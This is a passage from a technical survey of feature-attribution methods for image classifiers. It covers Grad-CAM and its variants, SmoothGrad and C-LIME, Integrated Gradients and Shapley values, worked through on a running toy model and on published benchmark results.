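Summing makes more sense when the values are already contributions to the output, because the map stays additive. Suppose that x2 and x3 in the running model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3 are two channels of one pixel. Each has a Shapley value of 1, so the pixel scores 2 and the map still sums to 4. However, replacing the whole pixel with the baseline lowers the output by 3, not 2. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proposes scores whose sum over channels equals the effect of replacing the whole position, which ordinary Shapley values do not guarantee. In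 the running model, the pixel would then score 3 and x1 would score 4, so the map would no longer be additive.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) merges the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer. Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at location p, and Z is the number of locations.

1. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ_p ∂f/∂Aₖ(p).
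2. At each location, add up the feature maps with these weights: s(p) = Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p).
3. Set negative totals to zero: φ(p) = max(0, s(p)).

A program then enlarges the result, which is often only 7×7 or 14×14, to the size of the image.

The first two steps are exactly additive in networks that average each feature map over all locations and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. In these networks, every location in a map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Before step 3, the scores sum to the class score minus its value when all the feature maps are zero.

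In other networks, the averaging can erase large differences between locations. Suppose one feature map contains x1, x2 and x3 from the running model, plus a fourth value of 1 that the model ignores. The gradients are 4, 3, 3 and 0, which average 2.5, so Grad-CAM gives all four locations a score of 2.5, including the one that has no effect.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe Grad-CAM's averaging as an approximation of the full table of gradients, which has one row per location and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its mean. They prove that the best approximation using a single pattern over locations, shared by all feature maps, is always at least as close to the full table. The two are equally close only if that pattern has the same value at every location.

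Step 3 breaks additivity in every network that produces negative totals. Location scores of 5 and −2 sum to 3, but after step 3 they sum to 5. It also breaks linearity in the model. If two classifiers use the same feature maps and assign totals of +3 and −2 to the same location, the sum of the classifiers assigns it +1, but their separate Grad-CAM scores of 3 and 0 sum to 3. Steps 1 and 2 preserve linearity because they only average and add gradients.

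Selvaraju and colleagues included step 3 to show only evidence for the class, since negative locations probably belong to other classes. They found that without it, maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

Grad-CAM also uses the gradient at a single input, so saturation can affect its weights. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) replaces that gradient with a smoothed version of Expected Gradients before averaging over locations. Many other variants exist, but they are hard to rank because their papers do not all use the same benchmark (*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, 2026).

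### Other ways to weight feature maps

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) changes the weights to improve maps of images with several objects of the same class. It drops negative gradients before adding them up, and gives each location its own coefficient aₖ(p):

αₖ = Σ_p aₖ(p) · max(0, ∂f/∂Aₖ(p))

The coefficients seem to make little difference in practice. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, show that the usual software computes them as

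aₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + Tₖ · ∂f/∂Aₖ(p))

where Tₖ is the sum of all values in feature map k. The second term in the denominator was usually small, so most coefficients were close to 1/2. On one image they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, leaving out extreme values. But the denominator can also come close to zero, and over 10,000 images the coefficients reached −1,398,101 and 559,241. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants even though they depend on the feature maps. They conclude that Grad-CAM++ is essentially Grad-CAM without the negative gradients.

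Score-CAM, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the image, and records the resulting change sₖ in the class score relative to a baseline. A softmax turns these changes into weights:

αₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Score-CAM's weights are positive and sum to one, so the weighted sum is a convex combination of the feature maps. It is neither additive nor linear in the model, because the exponential changes the relative sizes of the effects. A feature map with no effect still gets a positive weight, and if no map had any effect, Score-CAM would still output their plain average. When the scores are probabilities, the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, so the result may be close to that average even when the maps' effects differ.

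Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by the drop in the class score when that map is removed. This is occlusion applied to feature maps instead of image patches, so it overcounts interactions in the same way. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM each need one run of the model per feature map.

HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient before summing over feature maps. NormGrad, by Rebuffi and colleagues, also keeps the locations separate, but multiplies two Euclidean norms:

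φ(p) = ‖g(p)‖ · ‖A(p)‖

Here g(p) and A(p) are the lists of gradients and feature-map values at location p. The product measures how much the location would contribute to a change in the layer's weights during training, in either direction. With gradients (+3, −3) and values (1, 1), NormGrad gives 6, while HiResCAM gives 0. A "selective" version of NormGrad takes the norm of only the positive products, and gives 3.

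The next table shows these methods applied to the running model, with x1, x2 and x3 at three different locations. It covers two layouts, one where they share a feature map and one where each has its own map, with zeros elsewhere that the model ignores. The calculations leave out resizing and rescaling.

| Method | One shared feature map | Three separate feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) | (1.33, 1, 1) |
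| Score-CAM | (1, 1, 1) | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) |
| Ablation-CAM | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 3, 3) |
| HiResCAM | (4, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3) |
| NormGrad | (4, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3) |

None of these maps sums to the output of 4. The methods that use one weight per feature map can distinguish x1 from the other features only if x1 has its own map.

### What happens when negative gradients disappear

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested what happens when a method drops negative gradients or takes absolute values before merging. On VGG-16, they compared several methods, including standard Grad-CAM and a version that takes absolute values.

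One test compares two versions of the pointing game on photographs containing several classes of object. The first uses a separate map for each class, and the second reuses the map for the model's top class for every object in the photograph. If a method marks different places for different classes, its accuracy should be much lower in the second version. Similar accuracy in both versions suggests that the maps mark the same place whichever class they are supposed to explain.

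They also measured the correlation between the maps for the model's most likely and least likely classes. A value near 1 means the two maps are nearly the same.

| Method | Pointing game (%) | Restricted version (%) | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1 | 48.9 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 66.2 | 54.1 | 0.37 |
| FullGrad | 58.4 | 50.5 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 60.4 | 58.1 | 0.69 |
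| The same, in the earliest block of layers | 40.7 | 40.6 | 0.99 |

Taking absolute values almost eliminated the difference between the two pointing games. In the earliest layers, the maps for the most and least likely classes were practically identical.

For the parameter-randomisation test, Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, from the last layer back to the first, and checked how much the maps changed. Maps made with absolute values barely changed and still showed the outlines of objects. The method whose maps changed least added up absolute-value maps from every layer.

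Suppose one feature map detects a cat on the left of an image and another detects a dog on the right. For the class "cat", the two maps have weights of +3 and −3, so the left scores 3 and the right −3. For "dog", the signs are reversed. Grad-CAM sets the negative total to zero, so it marks only the animal that matches the class. If the method used the weights' absolute values instead, both sides would score 3 for both classes.

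Feature-map values are usually non-negative, so a sum with positive weights shows every place where the network detected something. In early layers, these places are mostly edges, which makes the map look sharp. Changing the class or randomising the later layers can change the sizes of the weights, but the weights stay positive, so no part of the image can get a negative score.

Guided Backprop, which also drops negative signals, was similarly insensitive to the class. Its maps for the most and least likely classes had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.44 for the plain gradient.

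### The case for keeping magnitudes

A map that marks both the cat and the dog can be correct, because in the example the dog lowers the "cat" score by as much as the cat raises it. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), absolute gradients show which features need the smallest change to affect the output most. They can therefore help a user see what affects a prediction, but not what supports it. A map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized is unsuitable for either purpose.

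Using only positive gradients can also improve results. Lerma and Lucas point out that Grad-CAM++ performed significantly worse in its original paper when it kept negative gradients. They suggest that its advantage over Grad-CAM comes from dropping these gradients rather than from its complicated coefficients. This need not contradict the results of Khakzar and colleagues, who chose photographs with several kinds of object. When a photograph has only one kind, a map that marks every object will usually still mark the right one.

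The sign of an importance score sometimes carries little information. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that batch normalisation, a common operation that re-centres the values inside a network, effectively randomises the signs of individual contributions. They tested this by blurring maps of gradient times input so that neighbouring positive and negative scores could cancel. Blurring greatly improved the maps of a network without batch normalisation, but did not consistently help when they added batch normalisation.

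In methods based on matrix decomposition, the sign can be arbitrary. Such a method may weight feature maps by the main pattern in their gradients, but the decomposition determines this pattern only up to a factor of −1. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that standard software returned the opposite of the average gradient's direction on 90.7% of everyday photographs and on every brain scan. When the sign is reversed, setting negative scores to zero keeps the wrong regions. One such method, PCG-CAM, avoids this by taking absolute values, and without them its segmentation score fell from 47.6 to 10.2. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead multiply the pattern over feature maps by the matching pattern over locations. Both patterns change sign together, so their product stays the same and the method can keep positive and negative evidence separate.

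The evidence for ignoring signs in path methods is also weaker for single images than for averages. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, the methods' typical ranges of fidelity scores overlapped substantially.

### Merging layers

Late layers distinguish classes better, while early layers have finer grids. Rebuffi and colleagues combined maps from several layers with weights γⱼ that sum to one, using either a weighted average or a weighted product:

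φ(p) = Σⱼ γⱼ · φⱼ(p) or φ(p) = Πⱼ φⱼ(p)^γⱼ

The average is a convex combination, so a high score in one layer can make up for a low score in another. In the product, a zero in any layer with a positive weight makes the result zero.

They report that a weighted combination of layers gave the best overall result in each of four pointing-game comparisons. But only two of their nine methods improved in all four: selective NormGrad and the sum of gradient times feature-map value. Combining layers raised the latter's accuracy from 74.5% to 77.4% on difficult images with VGG16, but lowered Grad-CAM's from 74.0% to 67.8%. Grad-CAM works poorly in earlier layers because their feature maps respond to many classes, and it averages away the differences between gradients at different locations that could have separated those classes.

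Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that the benefit of adding a finer layer depends on the object's size. An object covering 5% of an image occupies only about 2.5 cells of a 7×7 grid, and no choice of weights can locate it more precisely than one cell. They predicted that a finer layer would help when the object covers fewer than about four cells, and their results changed direction between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. Adding a finer layer raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest.

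The method rescales each layer's map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. This makes the maps easy to combine, but it also lets a layer with tiny scores influence the result as much as one with large scores.

FullGrad avoids this problem in its original form. It divides the output among the input values and the constants, or biases, that the network adds in each layer, without taking absolute values. The heatmap version takes absolute values before summing over feature maps and layers, so it is no longer additive. This version was one of the less class-sensitive methods in the table above.

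### Comparing methods at the same layer

Most comparisons apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer but Integrated Gradients to the input pixels. Grad-CAM therefore explains only the last part of the network, which is easier. Rao and colleagues removed this advantage by testing every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18.

One study combined four confidently classified photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the photograph of the class being explained. Gradient methods did little better than chance when applied at the input. At the final layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer, not its aggregation rule.

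The methods still differed in another test, in which Rao and colleagues put the same class in two corners and gave each photograph its own classifier, so the other photographs could not affect its score. Grad-CAM marked both corners, although only one could have influenced the output. It made this error because it applies one weight to every location in a feature map, as in the example with the ignored fourth value. Layer-CAM, which does not average gradients over locations, avoided the error, as did gradient times input.

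Resolution also explained part of the difference. When Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level maps from Integrated Gradients, the maps located the right photograph on VGG11 better than Grad-CAM did at the final layer. The correlation between the two methods' localisation scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning that they did well on the same images more often. These tests can detect scores placed where they cannot belong, but they cannot confirm that the scores within the right photograph are correct.

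### Tests on current vision models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 saliency methods on a convolutional network and seven transformer-based models. The table shows the share of each map's total score that fell within the exact outline of the object. A random map's share would be 0.18.

| Model | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
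| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM did poorly on EfficientViT, which uses a simplified form of attention. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention, which spreads information over the whole grid. By the last layer, a location may hold little information about the image patch in the same position, so a heatmap computed from that layer can mark the wrong part of the image even if it describes the layer correctly.

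Grad-CAM++ was very unstable on ViT-B/16. It scored 17.18 on a standard measure of how much small input changes alter the map, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to a denominator that can approach zero, a weakness Lerma and Lucas had already found in convolutional networks.

This benchmark does not show which merging rule is most faithful. It takes the absolute value of every map before scoring, so it cannot measure whether keeping signs helps, and it compares Grad-CAM at a late layer with gradient methods at the input. Its faithfulness correlations were all close to zero and could not distinguish the methods.

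In a single-layer test, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that their method concentrated its score on brain tumours 2.19 times as strongly as a uniform map, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. Their method keeps the strongest patterns in the gradients and discards most of the rest. HiResCAM uses the exact gradients but located the tumours less well, so better localisation did not mean a closer match to how the model responds to small changes.

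For transformers, "Grad-CAM" can refer to many different methods. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible versions for a single ViT-B/16, depending on the layer, the values taken from it and how the gradients become weights. One choice is whether to set negative values to zero before or after adding up the attention heads, the parallel units that mix information between patches. If two heads give a patch +3 and −3, the patch scores 3 if negatives are zeroed before adding and 0 if they are zeroed after. Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues examined, only 26 justified using Grad-CAM on transformers or explicitly followed earlier work that had adapted it.

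## When do gradient and masking methods give the same scores?

In the running model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1) with baseline (0,0,0), the gradient gives the same scores as removing one feature at a time, (4, 3, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value, (2, 1, 1). In each pair, the first method uses only derivatives and the second uses only outputs. Both agreements depend on the form of the model. SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME agree more generally.

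### SmoothGrad without gradients

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues introduce this variant, C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Ordinary LIME switches features on and off. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to them, runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear function to the outputs, with equal weights and no penalty. The slopes of this function are the scores. If both methods use the same noise, their expected scores are identical. With independent noise εᵢ of standard deviation σ in each feature, both equal

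φᵢ = cov(εᵢ, f(x + ε)) / σ²

The covariance is positive if the output tends to rise when the noise raises feature i. The proof works out each method's expected score separately:

1. C-LIME minimises the expected value of (b₀ + Σᵢ bᵢ·εᵢ − f(x + ε))². Setting the derivative with respect to bᵢ to zero gives bᵢ·σ² = E[εᵢ·f(x + ε)], because the noise has mean zero and is independent across features. The right-hand side is the covariance.
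2. SmoothGrad's expected score is ∫ (∂f/∂εᵢ)·p(ε) dε, where p is the Gaussian density. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, and the derivative of p is −(εᵢ/σ²)·p. The integral therefore equals E[εᵢ·f(x + ε)]/σ², a result known as Stein's identity.

When we multiply the running model's output by ε1 and average, only the 4·ε1 term contributes, so the covariance is 4σ² and the score of x1 is 4. The same calculation gives x2 and x3 scores of 3 each.

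A user who can run a model but can't compute its gradients can therefore use C-LIME to estimate its SmoothGrad map. C-LIME also has SmoothGrad's weaknesses. For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with σ = 1, both methods give the feature a score of 0.16, although removing it lowers the output by 1.

Stein's identity requires Gaussian noise. For f = x³ at x = 0, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average gradient is 1 but the fitted slope is 0.6. The identity also requires a model without jumps, a condition missing from the paper's statement of it. A function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has a gradient of zero on both sides, so SmoothGrad gives 0 there, while C-LIME with σ = 1 gives 0.40. Decision trees are made of such steps, so SmoothGrad gives 0 on them even where C-LIME does not.

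For SmoothGrad to match C-LIME, the gradients must also keep their signs. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute gradients, but point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed model. At the peak of f = 1 − (x − 1)², signed SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give 0, while the average absolute gradient is about 1.6σ. Like the absolute version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no counterpart in C-LIME's linear fit. Adding a squared penalty to C-LIME shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

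### Sample size and stability

These equalities hold for averages over infinitely many samples. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues show that the estimate is within a distance e of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ C · (G/e)² · ln(d/δ)

Here d is the number of features, G is the maximum length of the gradient and C is an unspecified constant. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that this type of bound depends on the network's weights through G, so a network with steep gradients may need many more samples than a smooth one.

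For C-LIME on a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the corresponding condition is

n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(eσ², eσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

This grows slightly faster than the number of features, whereas SmoothGrad's requirement grows only with its logarithm.

The number of samples Agarwal and colleagues needed in experiments was far below these bounds. They used small neural networks on simulated data with 2 features, company bankruptcy data with 15 and online shopping data with 11. About 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely. On the bankruptcy data, the methods agreed faster with smaller noise, although the C-LIME bound increases as σ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this mismatch comes from worst-case steps in their proof. The methods agreed more slowly for a network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

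The paper also proves that moving the input by a small distance changes the expected maps by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. It gives this multiple as G/(2σ), but the proof misses a factor of two, and the correct bound is G/σ. For example, f = |x| has a gradient of length 1, so the published bound would be 0.5/σ, but its SmoothGrad score changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0. More noise therefore guarantees a more stable map, but the map then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area.

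### One fitting problem, eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju extend the comparison in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight methods all fit a linear function g to the model near the input, by minimising an expected loss:

g* = argmin over g of E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

The random change ξ defines the neighbourhood, the inputs on which the fit should be good. The loss ℓ measures the error as the squared difference between either outputs or gradients. Averaging gradients counts as fitting a linear model because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, and the single gradient that best matches many different ones by squared difference is their average.

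| Method | Neighbourhood | Fit to | Scores in the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | gradients | (4, 3, 3) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradients | (4, 3, 3) |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs | (4, 3, 3) |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by a factor close to 1 | gradients | (4, 3, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | gradients | (2, 1, 1) |
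| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | outputs | (4, 3, 3) |
| LIME, image setting | masks close to the full input count more | outputs | (2.32, 1.32, 1.32) |
| KernelSHAP | masks with Shapley weights | outputs | (2, 1, 1) |

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backprop, FullGrad and DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a baseline through the network) do not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues compared the methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. SmoothGrad and the gradient gave similar scores. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were closer to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion than to the other gradient methods.

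The scores differ because some methods measure the model's slope for each feature, while others measure the feature's contribution to the output. For f = 10·x1 + 2·x2 at (0.1, 3), with a baseline of zero, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the slopes, (10, 2). The other five methods, including LIME without its penalty, give (1, 6), because they multiply each slope by the feature's value. The two groups rank the features in opposite order, and noise, saturation or interactions cannot be the cause because the model is linear.

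Han and colleagues recommend methods that exactly recover a linear model. For continuous features, they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, and would also accept Integrated Gradients and gradient times input without the final multiplication by the input. For features that can only be 0 or 1, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. The advice for continuous features assumes that the user wants the model's weights. A user who wants to know how much each feature contributed to the output of 7 needs the scores (1, 6) instead.

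The objection to masks on continuous features is stronger for models that oscillate. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so masking with a zero baseline gives the feature no importance at x = 1, although the slope there is −π.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) restates the fitting account for saliency methods. It also argues that methods for scoring training examples and a model's internal components use the same techniques as saliency methods, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For example, one method for scoring training examples fits a linear function that predicts the model's output from which examples were in the training set.

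### No map fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the worst error of the best linear function over all inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)

No matter how well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This is because every linear function has an error at least this large at some point, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point.

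On the eight masks of the running model, the smallest possible worst error is 1. The scores (2, 1, 1) achieve it if the predictions start at −1 instead of 0. The prediction for the full input is then 3, while the model returns 4. Starting at 0 makes that prediction exact but raises the worst error to 2.

The theorem still allows some methods to be better than others. The neighbourhood where a map fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. Also, d(f, G) is zero for a linear model, so one explanation can fit it everywhere. A user should therefore first decide which changes to the input matter, then choose a method that fits the model on those changes.

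The choice of how to perturb features also affects evaluation. When Han and colleagues set the lowest-scored features to zero, the methods that report amounts were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added Gaussian noise to those features instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient were best. A deletion test that replaces features with a baseline is therefore likely to favour methods that use similar replacements.

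A good local fit also reveals little if the model could behave in any way elsewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that common explanations are uninformative beyond the prediction itself under weak assumptions about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. For example, a slope of 4 at one point does not limit the output 0.1 away. But if the slope can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, raising the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by 0.395 to 0.405.

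### How each method divides an interaction

The fitting account explains where a method should be accurate, but it does not show directly what happens to interactions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, do this by expanding the model in a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant times powers of the features' distances from the baseline. Terms with one feature are independent effects, and terms with several are interactions. A score is then a weighted sum:

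φᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ_S · J(S)

Here ψ(j) is the total independent effect of feature j, and J(S) is the total effect of the interaction among exactly the features in S.

The series uses derivatives, but Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) can also be computed from masked outputs:

J(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(x_T)

For the three features of the running model, this gives 4 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3, which is the interaction term. All the methods below assign the independent effect of x1, which is 1, entirely to x1, so they differ only in how they divide the interaction.

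| Method | Fraction credited to each feature | Credit to each feature | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 1/(number of features in the interaction) | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | feature's power/(sum of powers) | 1 | 3 |

Gradient times input also gives each feature a score of 3. Differentiating a product with respect to xᵢ and multiplying by xᵢ gives the product times the exponent of xᵢ. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from zero to the input before multiplying by xᵢ, which divides the score by the sum of the exponents. That sum is 3 here, so each feature gets a score of 1.

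Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree in the running model because every feature in the interaction has a power of 1. For 3·x1²·x2 at (1,1), Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1) and the Shapley value gives (1.5, 1.5). The models 3·x1²·x2 and 3·x1·x2 have the same output on every mask, so a method that uses only these outputs cannot distinguish them. Integrated Gradients can, because it uses the gradients between 0 and 1, where x1² changes differently from x1.

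Deng and colleagues propose three requirements for a faithful map. A feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature, an interaction should go only to the features involved, and their shares of it should add up to exactly its full amount. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients meet all three. Removal fails the third because it assigns a total of 9 to an interaction worth 3. Removing whole patches can also break the second by crediting a pixel with an interaction that involves only its neighbours. These are reasonable rules for dividing up an output, but a user who wants to know what happens when one feature is removed would still need the removal scores.

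The series requires derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks in many networks, so Deng and colleagues suggest analysing a smooth approximation instead. Even then, a series around a distant baseline may not describe the model at the input. For min(x, 1), the series at x = 0 is x, which predicts 2 at x = 2 instead of 1. The formula for J(S) in terms of masks works for any model, so the weights for removal and the Shapley value do not depend on the series.

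### What the GRALIS theorem establishes

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, states a still more general result. Fanale is the paper's only author. If a feature's score depends linearly and continuously on a set of measurements Δᵢ(q), then it must be a weighted integral of them, with unique weights w(q):

φᵢ = ∫_Q w(q) · Δᵢ(q) dμ(q)

Each q identifies one measurement, and μ specifies how to sum over the measurements. For the Shapley value, q is a set of features, Δᵢ(q) is the gain from adding feature i to that set, and w(q) is the Shapley weight. For Integrated Gradients, q is a position on the line from the baseline, Δᵢ(q) is the derivative at that position, and w(q) is the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

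The proof applies the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functions on spaces of functions. The proof assumes that the measurements are fixed in advance and that the score is linear and continuous in them, and these assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. With finitely many measurements, the theorem reduces to the familiar fact that a linear function of several numbers is a weighted sum of them. The theorem does not determine which measurements to use, and the proof treats each feature separately, so different features may need different measurements and weights.

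The theorem does not require scores to sum to the change in output, although the abstract describes the class as "additive, linear and continuous". It also does not require the weights to be positive or sum to one. Fanale adds those conditions separately for the GRALIS method, which discounts interactions.

Grad-CAM belongs to the class only without its final step, which breaks linearity by setting negative totals to zero. The abstract also excludes saliency methods with smoothing, which is too broad. Signed SmoothGrad is an average of gradients over noise, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that it is linear in the model. The exclusion is correct for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which are not linear in the model.

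Fanale acknowledges the broader framework of Gevaert and Saeys (2024) in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. Gevaert and Saeys show that any method based on removing features corresponds to a value or interaction index from game theory. Fanale argues that their framework would need an extension to describe the GRALIS method, which moves features gradually from the baseline instead of only switching them on or off.

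### What drives the scores apart

The next table compares two gradient methods with two masking methods, using a baseline of zero throughout.

| Model and input | Gradient times input | Removal | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·x1 + 2·x2 at (0.1, 3) | (1, 6) | (1, 6) | (1, 6) | (1, 6) |
| x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1) | (4, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
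| 3·x1²·x2 at (1,1) | (6, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1,1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| min(x1, 1) + x2 at (2,1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Gradient times input gives a feature the same score as removal whenever the output changes linearly as that feature moves to the baseline. This holds for the running model because each feature appears only to the first power. The model's interaction term still makes these scores differ from those of Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which also account for the feature's effect when other features are partly or wholly absent.

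Gradient times input and removal give different scores when one feature saturates alone (last row of the table). When two redundant features saturate together (the row above), these two methods give the same scores, but those scores differ from the ones given by Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

Saturation along the path does not occur in a network without bias terms whose only nonlinear step sets negative values to zero. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so the gradient is constant on the line from zero to the input, and gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients. According to Sarpong and Commey, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation also gives the same scores in these networks. The scores are no longer equal when the network has biases.

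Gradient and masking scores agree more closely when the change to the input is small, because any smooth model is nearly linear over a small enough distance. In the running model, removing x2 gives a score of 3, its Shapley value is 1, and adding it alone gives 0. With a baseline of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead, these scores per unit of change are 3, 2.71 and 2.43, all close to the gradient of 3. A black image is usually a distant baseline for a photograph, so there is little reason to expect such close agreement there.

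The noise level matters similarly, even within one method. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing only the noise level can make SmoothGrad-Squared give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

A disagreement between two methods can be informative about the model when the relationship between the methods is known. For instance, if gradient times input differs from removal with the same zero baseline, the output cannot be a linear function of that feature. A gap between removal and the Shapley value likewise reveals an interaction between features. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict in such cases when they conclude that a disagreement is informative only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input.

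Such comparisons require accurate estimates, because even methods with identical expected scores can disagree in practice. In the running model with σ = 0.1 and a large number of samples n, the typical error is about √(0.18/n) for a SmoothGrad score and √(0.63/n) for a C-LIME score. C-LIME therefore needs about 3.5 times as many samples for the same accuracy. Noise in x2 and x3 changes the slope for x1, which adds three times as much variance to C-LIME's estimate as to SmoothGrad's. The rest of the difference comes from the interaction between x2 and x3, which adds variance only to C-LIME's score for x1.

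The gap is much larger for images. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an unpenalised C-LIME fit needs at least 150,529 model runs to have a unique solution. Each gradient computation in SmoothGrad gives a derivative for every value, and users often average only 15 to 50 gradients.

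## Does it help if the scores add up to the model's output?

Additive scores divide the whole change in output among the features, in the output's own units. If a lender's model puts an applicant's risk 7 points above the baseline, an additive map might assign 4 points to missed payments, 5 to a short credit history and −2 to a steady income. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue that the size and sign of a score get their meaning from additivity.

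Additivity can also stop a method from overlooking a feature. The gradient of min(x, 1) at x = 2 is zero, but if x is the model's only feature, an additive rule must give it the whole change of 1 from the baseline output at x = 0. With several features, additivity alone doesn't ensure that the right feature gets credit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that if only one feature differs from the baseline, Integrated Gradients credits that feature because it gives zero to the unchanged ones. Another additive rule could credit an unchanged feature instead.

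*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring additivity, meaning that the scores sum to the model's output, leads to a contradiction without a baseline. For example, if a model always returns 5, no feature affects the output, so every score should be 0, but the scores would also have to sum to 5. The paper calls additivity overly restrictive and keeps only the requirement that scores be linear in the model.

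### Axioms that single out one rule

A second argument for additive rules is that a few more requirements, or axioms, leave only one rule standing. For methods that use only the outputs on masked inputs, four axioms are enough:

1. The scores are additive.
2. The scores are linear in the model.
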